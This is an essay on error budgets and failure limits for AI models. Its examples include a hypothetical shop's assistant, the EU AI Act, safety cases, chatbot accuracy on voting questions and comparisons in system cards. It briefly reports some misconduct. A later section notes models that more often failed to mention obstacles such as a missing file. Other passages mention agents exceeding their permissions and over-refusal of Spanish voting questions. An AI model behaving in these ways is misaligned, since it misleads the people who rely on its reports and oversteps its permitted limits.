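The right choice depends on which kinds of cases the assistant gets wrong. Suppose it reaches 2,000 wrong cases on day 20, and the graded sample shows that it gets 11% of refunds wrong but still 1% of everything else. About 6,667 refunds will arrive in the last ten days. Giving them to staff costs an extra $30,000 and prevents about 667 errors, or $45 each. Switching the assistant off costs $150,000 and prevents the same 667 errors, because staff also get 1% of the other cases wrong.

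The managers needed the breakdown by kind of case to make that choice. Google recommends using the budget to compare causes. In its example, a bad release uses 13% of a four-week budget and a failed database server uses 65%. But bad releases happen two or three times a year and the server fails once in five years, so over time releases use about twice as much of the budget and deserve attention first. Reviewers at the shop should record a probable cause for each wrong case as well as a grade.

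Rolling back works best soon after a problem appears. Google Cloud describes an incident in which developers suspected a slow piece of code and shipped a fix on day 16. The fix didn't help, and by then two weeks of daily releases had made a rollback impractical. The error budget ran out on day 20. If the shop changes its assistant's instructions every day, it should roll back at the first credible alarm and look for the cause afterwards.

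*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes adjusting an agent's autonomy gradually instead of using a single cut-off. The agent gets more autonomy while plenty of budget remains, loses some as the budget runs down, and gets no new powers once it is gone. The shop might let the assistant issue refunds alone while more than half the expected budget remains, and require approval below that. This reduces the harm before the limit is reached. However, the estimate of remaining cases ranges from 470 to 1,030, and that uncertainty would make the rules change back and forth by chance, so the shop should tighten them quickly and relax them slowly. The paper offers this approach as advice and does not describe a company's use of it.

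The traditional response to an exhausted error budget is to freeze changes. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) calls this a last resort. A team that normally spends 5% of its time on reliability could instead spend half until the service recovers. It could also put one person in charge of finding the causes, provided managers have already promised to act on that person's recommendations. If managers do impose a freeze and the budget uses a rolling window, the freeze can end only when the bad days drop out of the window. Hilton and colleagues would wait until about 20% of the budget is available again. They would also allow a rare exception, called a "silver bullet", for releasing one essential feature during the freeze, and would require a written investigation each time it is used.

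The shop also needs an exception for repairs. Correcting a wrong returns deadline means changing the assistant's instructions, which a strict freeze would prevent.

### When the supplier changes the model

A freeze stops the shop's own changes, but if the shop rents its model, the largest change may be a model update that the supplier controls. Such an update can make the assistant worse even if the shop has changed nothing. Thurgood's example policy lets a team keep working on features when another team's service caused the failure, but only if that other team has frozen its own releases. A supplier with thousands of customers won't freeze releases because one shop has exceeded its error budget.

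In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents and found that 17 used closed models from outside suppliers. Prompts and tests become fitted to one model's behaviour, so even a newer, more capable model can break them. For this reason, some teams keep the old model running beside the new one. Others avoid retraining models for their own purposes because they would have to repeat the work after every upgrade.

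Hilton and colleagues recommend asking the owners of a platform for its measured reliability and comparing that with the target. Often the platform won't change much, so the team has to become more resilient to its failures. For the shop, that means asking the supplier to provide a fixed model version and give notice before withdrawing it, and keeping a second model that has already passed the tests. Staff should practise the switch, because a fallback that nobody has tried may not work.

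Replaying the same stored cases every day helps locate the cause. If the results suddenly get worse and the shop has changed nothing, the model has probably changed. If the results stay the same while live errors rise, customers are more likely to be asking different things. The shop should keep the replayed cases out of its live error rate, because Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that real users experience.

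### Trial releases

A canary is a trial release that gives a new version to a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. Releasing it to 5% of traffic adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate. This helps most when the target is very strict. A total failure would use up a 99.999% service's monthly budget in 26 seconds if every user had the new version, but in 43 minutes if only 1% did.

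For the shop, 5% of traffic is about 167 cases a day. If a new version gets 10% of cases wrong, the trial causes about 13 extra errors a day, compared with 267 for a full release. Reviewers who read every trial case would find about 17 failures on the first day instead of the expected three, and could stop the trial that evening.

Smaller differences take much longer to find. To tell a 3% error rate from 2% reliably, reviewers need about 3,000 graded cases from each version, which take 18 days to collect at 5% of traffic. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* likewise says that trials on 1% of traffic or less suit crashes and obvious errors but not subtle changes. A clean first day therefore shows only that the new version isn't terrible. It provides almost no evidence about serious errors, since an assistant at the 0.1% limit would make only about one every six days in the trial.

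Both versions have to run at the same time on similar cases. If the shop compares this week with last week, a sale or a holiday can look like a change in the model. An unannounced supplier update prevents a proper comparison because it reaches every customer at once and leaves no old version to compare with. The shop can run a trial only if the supplier keeps both versions available.

The best figures on trial releases are for ordinary software. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that the company uses trial releases for more than 80% of its service releases, and that they blocked over 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. This is the company's own count, and many of the faults were probably technical errors that software can detect without judging an answer.

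### What companies say they do

Public evidence about error budgets for wrong answers is thin, and much of it comes from companies that sell monitoring software.

*Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025), an October conference talk by two Bloomberg engineers, describes service objectives for the company's AI platform. The example target is 99.9% successful requests, where any response without a server-error code counts as a success, as in Google's mobile-game example. The speakers call correctness a key issue for language models and mention models that judge other models, but their worked objectives cover errors and speed. They also say their dashboards are demonstrations, so the talk isn't evidence of Bloomberg's actual targets. OpenSearch's *SLOs*, the documentation for a monitoring tool, likewise uses non-error requests as its example of good events, and its example target is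 "99.9% of GenAI invocations succeed".

Grafana Labs sells monitoring software and has built an AI assistant for its users. Its *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?* (September 2026) explains how to turn a judge model's grades into pass rates. The company recommends separate budgets for a few behaviours, such as whether an answer is supported by the supplied documents and whether it does what the user asked, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. A judge might score answers from one to five, with four or more counting as a pass. The cut-off needs to be chosen as carefully as the budget, because counting threes as passes would lower the failure rate without improving any answers.

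Grafana Labs' *How to build a trust platform for your agent* (2026) draws on the company's experience with its own assistant. At first, people read a handful of conversations. The company then added judge models, along with alerts so that the engineer on duty can undo a harmful change. Conversations that score badly go into a test suite, which developers can run before each new release. The company warns that general-purpose judges, such as one for helpfulness, can be unreliable. It doesn't say how often its assistant fails or what failure rate it tolerates.

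In 2023 Honeycomb, another monitoring company, recommended objectives based on live data for its own language-model feature, arguing that developers can't write regression tests for it as they do for most software. Grafana's test suite suggests that this was too pessimistic, since stored cases can catch many old mistakes, though finding new ones requires live data.

Pan and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. Between April and November 2025, they surveyed people working on 86 systems in production or pilot use, in addition to conducting the 20 interviews. Of the 31 who answered the evaluation question, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used a judge model. Every interviewed team with a judge model also had people review some of the outputs. Two of these teams sent low-confidence answers to experts and randomly sampled the rest, much as the shop does. Feedback can be slow.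 A team working on insurance approvals learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the field has changed a great deal in a year. More importantly for error budgets, none of the study's 13 findings covers what failure rate teams tolerate or what they do when they exceed it. Sampling and human review are therefore better documented than cases where a budget for wrong answers forced a company to act, which are not well documented.

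Nobl9 writes that no AI lab publishes a numerical objective for its agents or commits to an error budget. The company sells software for managing objectives, so it has an interest in pointing this out, but research on service agreements describes a similar gap. *AgentSLA* (2025) found no agreed model of quality on which to base such agreements for agents, and proposed one. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) said it was still an open problem how much uncertainty a contract should tolerate. Companies rarely publish their failure rates, so private targets may well exist.

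### A licence to fail?

One objection to the word "budget" is that a team with 2,000 permitted errors will feel entitled to make them. Google's own language supports this objection, since Hilton and colleagues compare the error budget to a household budget, which is there for the service's owner to spend. If the shop has 900 permitted errors left on the 25th and uses them to launch a half-tested refund feature, its customers bear the consequences of those errors.

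Without a number, though, the assistant would make the same mistakes, and nobody would have agreed to count them or to act when they reached a set level. The objection is right about how a team may use the budget, and the shop can answer it by separating the budget from what it owes each customer. Staff correct every error they find, including the first of the month, and fix a known fault even when the budget has 1,900 errors left. A leak of personal data triggers its own response regardless of how much of the budget remains.

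The budget can also end up permitting any number of errors if managers raise it whenever the assistant exceeds it. Google suggests loosening an objective if a service misses it but its customers remain satisfied. This makes sense for slow pages, because users notice them. Many of the assistant's errors go unnoticed or unreported, so customer satisfaction alone can't justify raising the shop's limit.

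Punishing a team for an overspend gives its members a reason to hide failures. Thurgood writes that the example policy isn't meant as a punishment, and the policy requires a team to work on reliability if misclassified errors hid a missed target. In the shop, the estimated total depends on about 120 graded failures a month. If nervous reviewers passed one in ten of them, the estimate would fall by 200 cases, but customers would be no better off. The people who grade the cases should therefore not be the people whose work the budget can stop.

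## Writing the budget down and answering for it

The managers who agree to a budget may have left by the time someone has to enforce it, and a developer whose release it blocks will want to know where the number came from. The shop therefore needs a document that a newcomer could apply without asking anyone. A short one is enough:

| Part | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Use and operating envelope | Questions, refunds and order changes, in English and Spanish, about 100,000 cases a month. Staff handle everything else, including changes of delivery address. |
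| Failure definition | The shop's written rules for wrong cases and serious errors. Two reviewers grade each sampled case. |
| Limits over 30 days | Wrong cases: 2%. Serious errors: 0.1%, and never more than 100 (40 wrong payments, 30 order changes without consent, 30 skipped identity checks). Leaks of personal data: hard limit. |
| Reason for each number | 2%: at 2.5% the assistant would cost as much as staff. 100: the managers' own judgement of the most they can accept. Leaks: nobody can undo them. |
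| Evidence | Before release, reviewers graded 4,400 cases with all safeguards running. They found 66 wrong cases (1.5%) and no serious errors, which puts the serious rate below 0.07% with 95% confidence. No test is large enough for leaks, so the assistant can open only the current customer's records. |
| Owner | The head of customer service. The reviewers report to the head of finance. |
| Response | Any error found: correct it and compensate the customer. Budget spent: give the worst kinds of case to staff and stop all changes except repairs. Leak: cut off access to customer records at once. |
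| Next review | March 1, 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the model, the returns policy changes or someone proposes a new use. |

Teams can easily leave out the reasons for a budget, since everyone involved already knows them. Google's workbook on reliability recommends recording the rationale for each number, even if somebody made it up, so that later engineers don't mistake a guess for a finding. Written reasons also let a team see when a number is out of date. The shop's 2% depends on an average error costing $300. If the shop starts selling furniture and the average rises to $600, staff cost $5 + 1% × $600 = $11 a case, and the break-even rate falls to ($11 − $0.50) ÷ $600 = 1.75%. The old budget would then allow an assistant that costs more than the people it replaced, and someone who knew only the 2% would have no way to notice.

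The operating envelope also helps keep the owner from trusting the dashboard on kinds of cases nobody has tested. If the marketing team connects the assistant to a new French website, the percentage on the dashboard may well be under 2% while French cases are few, even though nobody has tested the assistant in French. The owner can point to the document as grounds for keeping those cases with staff until someone does.

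### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require companies in the European Union to write much of this down for "high-risk" systems, which carry the Act's heaviest duties. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that safety law already covers. The shop's assistant is in neither group, but it would probably join the first if the shop let it decide which customers may pay in instalments.

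The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to identify the risks and reduce them until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, so a low risk of one harm doesn't excuse a high risk of another. VDE, a German standards body, explains that the provider makes this assessment and that a system can't go on the market if its remaining risk isn't acceptable.

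How far a provider must go is less clear. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost. Read literally, that is stricter than ALARP, which takes cost into account. But the article covers only risks that design or information can "reasonably" reduce, and it refers to an "appropriate balance". *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) connects the Act's idea of acceptable risk with ALARP. On that reading, a provider could defend a remaining error by showing what it would have cost to prevent.

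Providers must also test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They set these thresholds before testing, as in a clinical trial, but the Act lets them choose the values. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying a rate. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties that level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An error rate that was appropriate last year may therefore no longer be appropriate once competing systems make half as many errors.

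The provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, which are for deployers, the organisations that put the system to work. Under *Article 13*, the instructions must include:

- the intended purpose
- the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, with the metrics used
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people
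- any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance

If the shop's assistant were high-risk, its instructions might state that it handles 98.5% of cases correctly, as judged by two reviewers, but only 97% in Spanish, and that the overall figure drops in January when refunds increase. A buyer could compare these figures with the accuracy on their own traffic. They would still not be an error budget, because declaring an accuracy of 98.5% doesn't commit anyone to act when accuracy falls to 96%.

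These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products, but a July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postponed both dates because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
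| Part of a product covered by safety law (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | The first significant change to its design after that date |
| Intended for public authorities and already on the market | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

Older systems could stay exempt for a long time if nobody changes them. A provider that regularly replaces the model behind its product has a weaker claim to the exemption, although the amendment doesn't specify whether a new model is a significant change of design. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety function to exclude software intended solely for user assistance or convenience, even inside a regulated product.

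### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Under the Act, somebody has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a target alone gives them little to judge. The shop can write "at most 40 wrong payments a month" without knowing whether its assistant will meet that target. A safety case gives them more evidence and reasoning to assess. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is "acceptably safe" for use in particular conditions. Industries where accidents kill people have long used them.

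A safety case for the limit on wrong payments could have three steps:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant attempts at most 400 wrong payments a month | Graded cases, before and after release | Reviewers miss some errors, or refunds increase in January |
| The refund program stops 90% of them | Staff plant known errors and count how many it blocks | The planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones |
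| The program is always running | A deliberately wrong payment every morning | It fails between two tests |

If all three claims hold, about 40 wrong payments a month get through. The last column is the most useful. If staff plant only payments that exceed the purchase price, the program will look excellent even though it misses refunds for goods the customer never returned. A sceptical reader can find this flaw before release by asking what the planted errors were. If the shop had only a target, it would find the flaw in the monthly figures, after it had lost the money.

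The argument still needs the target, since "acceptably safe" means little until someone says how many wrong payments are acceptable. It also needs someone to challenge it, because the people who write a safety case usually want to release the system and can unintentionally collect only the evidence that supports them. The shop should give the last column to somebody who gains nothing from the launch.

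OpenAI has begun to adopt the method for its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning may continue. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. A model must pass this review before staff can use it in everyday work, and again before public release.

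OpenAI's guidelines have counterparts to several entries in the shop's document. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers review each safety argument and any of them can veto the run. Managers responsible for the run answer for the argument in their performance reviews, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The guidelines therefore have owners and an agreed response, but no tolerated failure rate. A detailed Japanese account of the November guidelines, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that weak evidence can halt training or release, but the only limits it gives are for how quickly staff and systems respond.

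Developers have a good reason to leave out a rate for the worst outcomes: nobody can test for a one-in-a-million event during a training run, and an invented figure would look more certain than it is. That reason is much weaker for common failures that a developer can count, such as an agent exceeding its permissions in routine work. Without any number, the decision depends on what the reviewers find convincing at the time.

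### Outside auditors

A company that both writes and approves its own safety case has nobody to catch its mistakes. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI developer is xAI, signed a commitment with the White House centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By December 31, each company has to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The commitment is voluntary, with no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for the controls and reviews by company boards follow in January.

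None of the reported terms is a failure rate, though the January standards could still include one. Auditors could then check whether a company stayed within a stated limit, and not only whether it followed its own procedures.

That second kind of audit takes a lot of work, because an outside audit of a low failure rate needs thousands of cases, just as the original test did. If the shop's reviewers miss a fifth of all wrong cases and the true error rate is 2%, about 0.4% of the cases they passed are wrong. An auditor who regraded 500 of those would find two wrong cases on average, but about one time in eight would find none and might conclude that the reviewers miss nothing.

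### What the company owes the customer

Customers haven't agreed to a company's error budget, however well the company documents it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

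Air Canada didn't mention an error budget, and having one wouldn't have changed what happened to the passenger. Even if the chatbot had answered 99% of that month's questions correctly, he would still have received a wrong answer and paid the full fare.

A budget document could still matter in court. The passenger won because the airline had been negligent, meaning it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. A company that tested its assistant, graded samples and corrected known faults would be better able to rebut that claim. But the same document could lose it the case if it showed that managers knew about a wrong returns deadline and left it in place because the error budget wasn't used up. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and consumer law in many places requires a refund however careful the seller was. The shop is therefore safest if it pays for every wrong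 answer that costs a customer money and treats the budget as an internal rule.

Companies can also promise their customers a failure rate. If the shop sold its assistant to other retailers, it might keep its internal objective of 2% and promise them in the contract that no more than 3% of cases will be wrong. If it broke that promise, it would refund 10% of the monthly fee. The shop's managers can change the 2% on their own, but changing the 3% or the definition of a wrong case also requires the retailers' agreement, so the contract has to include that definition and name who does the grading.

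The contract should also state the sample size. With 6,000 graded cases a month, an assistant that is exactly on its 2% objective will almost never appear to exceed 3%. If a retailer graded only 200 cases, the same assistant would appear to exceed 3% in about one month in nine, and the shop would pay rebates because of chance variation in the sample. The rebate goes to the retailer, so a shopper who lost money because of a wrong answer still has a separate claim.

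### Whether to publish the number

The shop's managers might have several reasons to keep their limits private. One is that a newspaper could truthfully report that the shop tolerates 1,200 serious errors a year, while a competitor that makes twice as many but has never set a limit would get no such headline. This disadvantage of disclosing first is an argument for requiring every company to disclose, as the AI Act will for the accuracy of high-risk systems.

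Nobody could enforce an unwritten limit, so writing nothing down would be worse than the legal risk of a written one. The managers' lawyers may worry that a written tolerance proves the company expected to harm people. Keeping the document secret offers limited protection, because a court can often order a company to hand over internal documents.

Preventing fraud is a better reason for secrecy, though it justifies withholding only part of the document. Publishing the 0.1% limit wouldn't help thieves, but many would benefit from learning that the refund program can't check whether shoes were returned.

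Error rates from different companies may also be impossible to compare. If only one customer in ten complains about a wrong case, a rival with the same 2% error rate could count only complaints and advertise 0.2%. The shop can't prevent that, but it can publish its definition of an error beside its rate so that careful readers will see the difference.

In return, customers learn what risk they run when they choose the assistant over a person, and managers find it harder to raise the limit quietly after a bad month. Outsiders can also check the company's claims, as the insurance institute could check Waymo's because Waymo publishes its mileage.

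On balance, the shop should publish its limits, its definition of a wrong case, and how to reach a person or claim compensation. It should keep the known weaknesses of its safeguards private. It should also publish the measured rate of wrong cases each month, with its margin of error, because otherwise it could exceed an advertised 2% limit every month without customers knowing.

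## Budgets for a model with many uses

The shop's 2% has a clear meaning because the assistant does only a few things for one retailer. The company that trained the underlying model may sell it to thousands of other firms and also let the public ask it about homework, legal problems and medical worries. A single failure rate across all these uses depends as much on what people ask as on how good the model is.

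### The same model with a different failure rate

Suppose a model has two uses. The easier one makes up 90% of its traffic and fails 0.5% of the time, and the harder one makes up 10% and fails 5% of the time. The harder use later grows to 30% of traffic.

- overall failure rate = the sum, over all uses, of (share of traffic × failure rate)
- before: 90% × 0.5% + 10% × 5% = 0.95%
- after: 70% × 0.5% + 30% × 5% = 1.85%

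The failure rate has nearly doubled although the model hasn't changed. The model would exceed an overall budget of 1% as soon as the harder use passed 11% of traffic.

A change in the mix of uses can also hide a decline. If a new version fails 0.6% of the time at the easy use and 6% at the harder one, it is worse at both. But if the harder use has meanwhile shrunk to 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.87%, which a dashboard would show as an improvement.

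A use with little traffic barely affects a model's overall failure rate, however badly the model handles it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 0.51% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app concern elections or voting. Even if a third of those conversations contained a wrong answer, they would add only 0.17 percentage points to the app's overall US failure rate.

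To separate the uses, a developer has to sort real conversations by subject. Anthropic did this with 250,000 conversations from a single week. That sample is large enough to study elections, but requests that broke the company's election rules made up only about 0.002%. That would be about five conversations, far too few to show how often the model handles such requests badly.

### Khlaaf's case for an operating envelope

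Khlaaf argues that evaluating a general model's risk is "intractable" without a stated operating envelope, because the model has so many possible applications. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and both depend on where and how people use the system. Khlaaf contrasts this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

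Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, even when the same hazard appears in several of them. A wrong date is a nuisance to a customer asking when a sale ends, but it could keep someone from voting if the question was about a registration deadline. Each assessment would start by describing the application, the people involved, how data enters and leaves the system, the groups that harm could affect most, and the assets at stake.

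Others share Khlaaf's view. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, write that every safety case should describe the domain where the system will operate. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that a more general technology can cause harm in more ways, and that methods for assessing general-purpose AI were still too immature for good quantitative risk analysis.

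The argument is convincing against a single failure rate for a general model, but less so against all testing done before the uses are known. A developer can check whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent without knowing which firms will buy the model, because those instructions are dangerous in any use.

An operating envelope is also harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a car. A car's software can prevent it from driving in snow, but users can type any question into a chat window. As Ryan and McDermid point out, people describe an operating domain from their own understanding of what will vary, so the description will leave out uses that nobody expected.

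Khlaaf also doubts that anyone can set a tolerable risk for machine learning as site reliability engineers do for ordinary software, because the failures are too novel and unpredictable to quantify. An error budget for a model would be pointless if this were true of all failures, but reviewers can count common ones once the shop has written down its policies. The doubt is much better founded for harms that nobody has thought to define.

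### Who can measure what

Developers and deployers could divide the work in three ways.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | What they can measure | What they can't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for each use | The deployer | Whether each case ended correctly, by its own records and policies | Failures too rare to appear in its own traffic |
| A budget for each kind of harm | The developer | Rare failures, through very large tests and reports from all customers | Whether an answer was right for a particular customer |
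| Limits on permitted uses | The developer, in its terms of use | How often it detects a banned use | Banned uses that it fails to recognise |

Only the shop can tell whether a refund was right, because only it has the order records and the returns policy. But the shop would see a one-in-a-million failure about once in ten months, and one example rarely shows whether the shop's instructions or the model caused it. If 1,000 firms of the same size use the model, the failure happens 100 times a month, often enough for the developer to study.

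The developer's budget for a kind of harm has to hold for each use separately, because an average over all customers can hide a high failure rate for one of them. Suppose the developer allows an average of one leak of personal data per million requests. A hospital group with 1% of the traffic could have 90 leaks per million requests, and the developer would still meet its limit if the other customers had almost none.

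Banning a use narrows the range of permitted uses, which makes testing easier. A ban makes sense for uses such as setting doses of medicine, where errors are very harmful and there is little evidence that the model can do the job. But if people ignore the ban, the errors continue and nobody counts them.

In practice, developers and deployers need to combine these arrangements. The developer should tell the shop which conditions it tested and which faults it knows about, and the shop should report errors that seem to come from the model. The developer of a consumer chatbot is usually also its deployer, so it has to set the budget for each use itself.

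### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI chatbots and search tools. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The group's founder, Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, gives several failure rates, including the 14% that NPR later reported:

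| Questions | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Voting logistics | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Voting logistics | Could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| All questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |

If a million people each asked one question about voting logistics, the 5.9% rate means the answers could mislead 59,000 of them. The overall error rate of 5.1% does not show that the model did worse on logistics questions.

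The 14% is an average across seven chatbots with very different error rates. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The rate real voters experienced depends on which chatbots they used.

Refusals also matter here. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the replies were refusals, error messages or blank responses, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

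Other tests defined failure differently. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers as failures raises the failure rate, perhaps by a lot. ISD, a research institute, collected 400 answers from each of six models, covering ten states. It chose those states partly because their election rules had changed or might soon change, so the results probably overstate the error rate for the whole country.

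According to NPR, Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the nonprofit's test used the developer interface, through which other firms connect to the model. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

The objection is plausible. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the built-in instructions in its consumer app made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the developer interface without them. But the nonprofit tested whether dates and rules were accurate. Web search probably matters more for those, because Claude doesn't automatically know about events after its training. Anthropic had tested more than 600 prompts about the midterms to see whether they triggered a search, though a search can still return an outdated page.

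If the web results were comparable, they answer the objection for ordinary voters. Publishing both sets of results side by side, for the same questions on the same days, would show whether they were. The developer interface is also worth testing separately, since a local newspaper might use it to build a voting guide.

Gardner doesn't propose a tolerable rate, but argues that systems that "can't get simple facts straight" shouldn't provide them. Somebody should have set a tolerance before the election. The AI companies were best placed to do it, because they control the products and can see how many people ask about voting. But the errors harm voters, and election officials know best which mistakes make people lose their vote. It would have been sensible for officials to define the serious errors, for each company to publish a limit for them, and for outside researchers to check the results.

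Officials would need help with this. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research that calls for election administrators to have more money and expertise, and for better coordination between them, AI companies and civil society. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues that monitoring has to be continuous if policymakers and the public are to have a say in how AI affects politics. A legislature could also set the limit itself. That would be fairly safe for polling dates, which have an official answer, but a government that set error limits for answers about candidates could use them to favour its own side.

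Voters can look up a deadline on an official website, so a chatbot's error rate should be barely higher than the website's. A rate of 5.9% is much too high by that standard. The companies can also avoid relying on what the model learned in training. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT gets registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. A chatbot without such a source could send voters to the official page, much as the shop's assistant hands difficult cases to staff.

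### What system cards compare

A system card is an AI developer's report on how it tested a new model and what safeguards it added. The main safety claims in recent cards compare the new model with earlier ones. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and cites a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gives automated safety results as percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these comparisons includes a rate of misbehaviour that the company would consider too high.

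The cards do use fixed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on whether the model's biological capabilities reach levels called "High" and "Critical". These thresholds concern what the model could help someone do, so a model can stay below them and still misbehave often in ordinary work.

Comparisons are more practical than limits on test scores. Developers build their tests around cases that models still get wrong, because older tests have become too easy to show any difference between models. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that the error rates on such a test don't represent average traffic. A model that fails 10% of these difficult conversations might fail 1% or 0.01% of ordinary ones, so users would learn little from a limit on the test score. The main score also doesn't count needless refusals, because it measures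 only whether the model avoided disallowed output.

Comparing versions works well for detecting large regressions. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, compared an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with earlier models, all with a separate layer of safeguards switched off. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the new variant, unlike the earlier models, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. The variants with full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

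Companies also release models with regressions they know about. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but a firm that uses the models elsewhere may have to write its own.

Small regressions can add up unnoticed, as in the example of five updates to IDx-DR, because tests with an ordinary number of cases rarely detect them. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and each of the next six versions adds 0.3 percentage points to the failure rate. The developer tests every version on 1,000 new cases and checks for a rise that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

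| Comparison | True failure rates | Chance that the test detects the rise |
|---|---|---|
| First update with the original | 1.3% and 1.0% | 9% |
| Sixth update with the fifth | 2.8% and 2.5% | 6% |
| Sixth update with the original | 2.8% and 1.0% | 84% |

The failure rate nearly triples over the six updates, yet each update will probably pass a comparison with the one before. Larger tests would help, but if the developer accepts any rise below half a percentage point as minor, all six would pass even with perfect measurement.

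A rule that a new version must be better on most measures is even looser. Sonnet 5 had "a few minor regressions", including one in how it responds when someone else has written the beginning of its answer. The other improvements may outweigh that. But if the same measure got slightly worse at every release while the rest improved, the declines could add up even though the claim of progress in each card was true.

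Readers also can't easily detect such a drift by adding up the published changes. In another card, OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from those published at launch. A developer can solve this by rerunning the same tests on an unchanged copy of an old version and setting a maximum for each important kind of failure. For users, the most informative maximum would apply to a random sample of real traffic for a stated use.

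### One failure in a million

If people send a model a billion messages a day, a failure that happens once in a million messages happens 1,000 times a day. If the failure is a bad recipe, the total hardly matters, because extra traffic leaves each user's risk unchanged and produces more good recipes too. The total matters more when the failure harms people outside the conversation, who get no benefit from the extra messages. It also matters when users are trying to cause the failure, because someone who can automatically send a million versions of a forbidden request should expect about one success.

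For harms like these, a developer needs a ceiling on the number of failures, like the shop's limit of 100 serious errors a month. A ceiling of one failure a day would require a failure rate of one in a billion.

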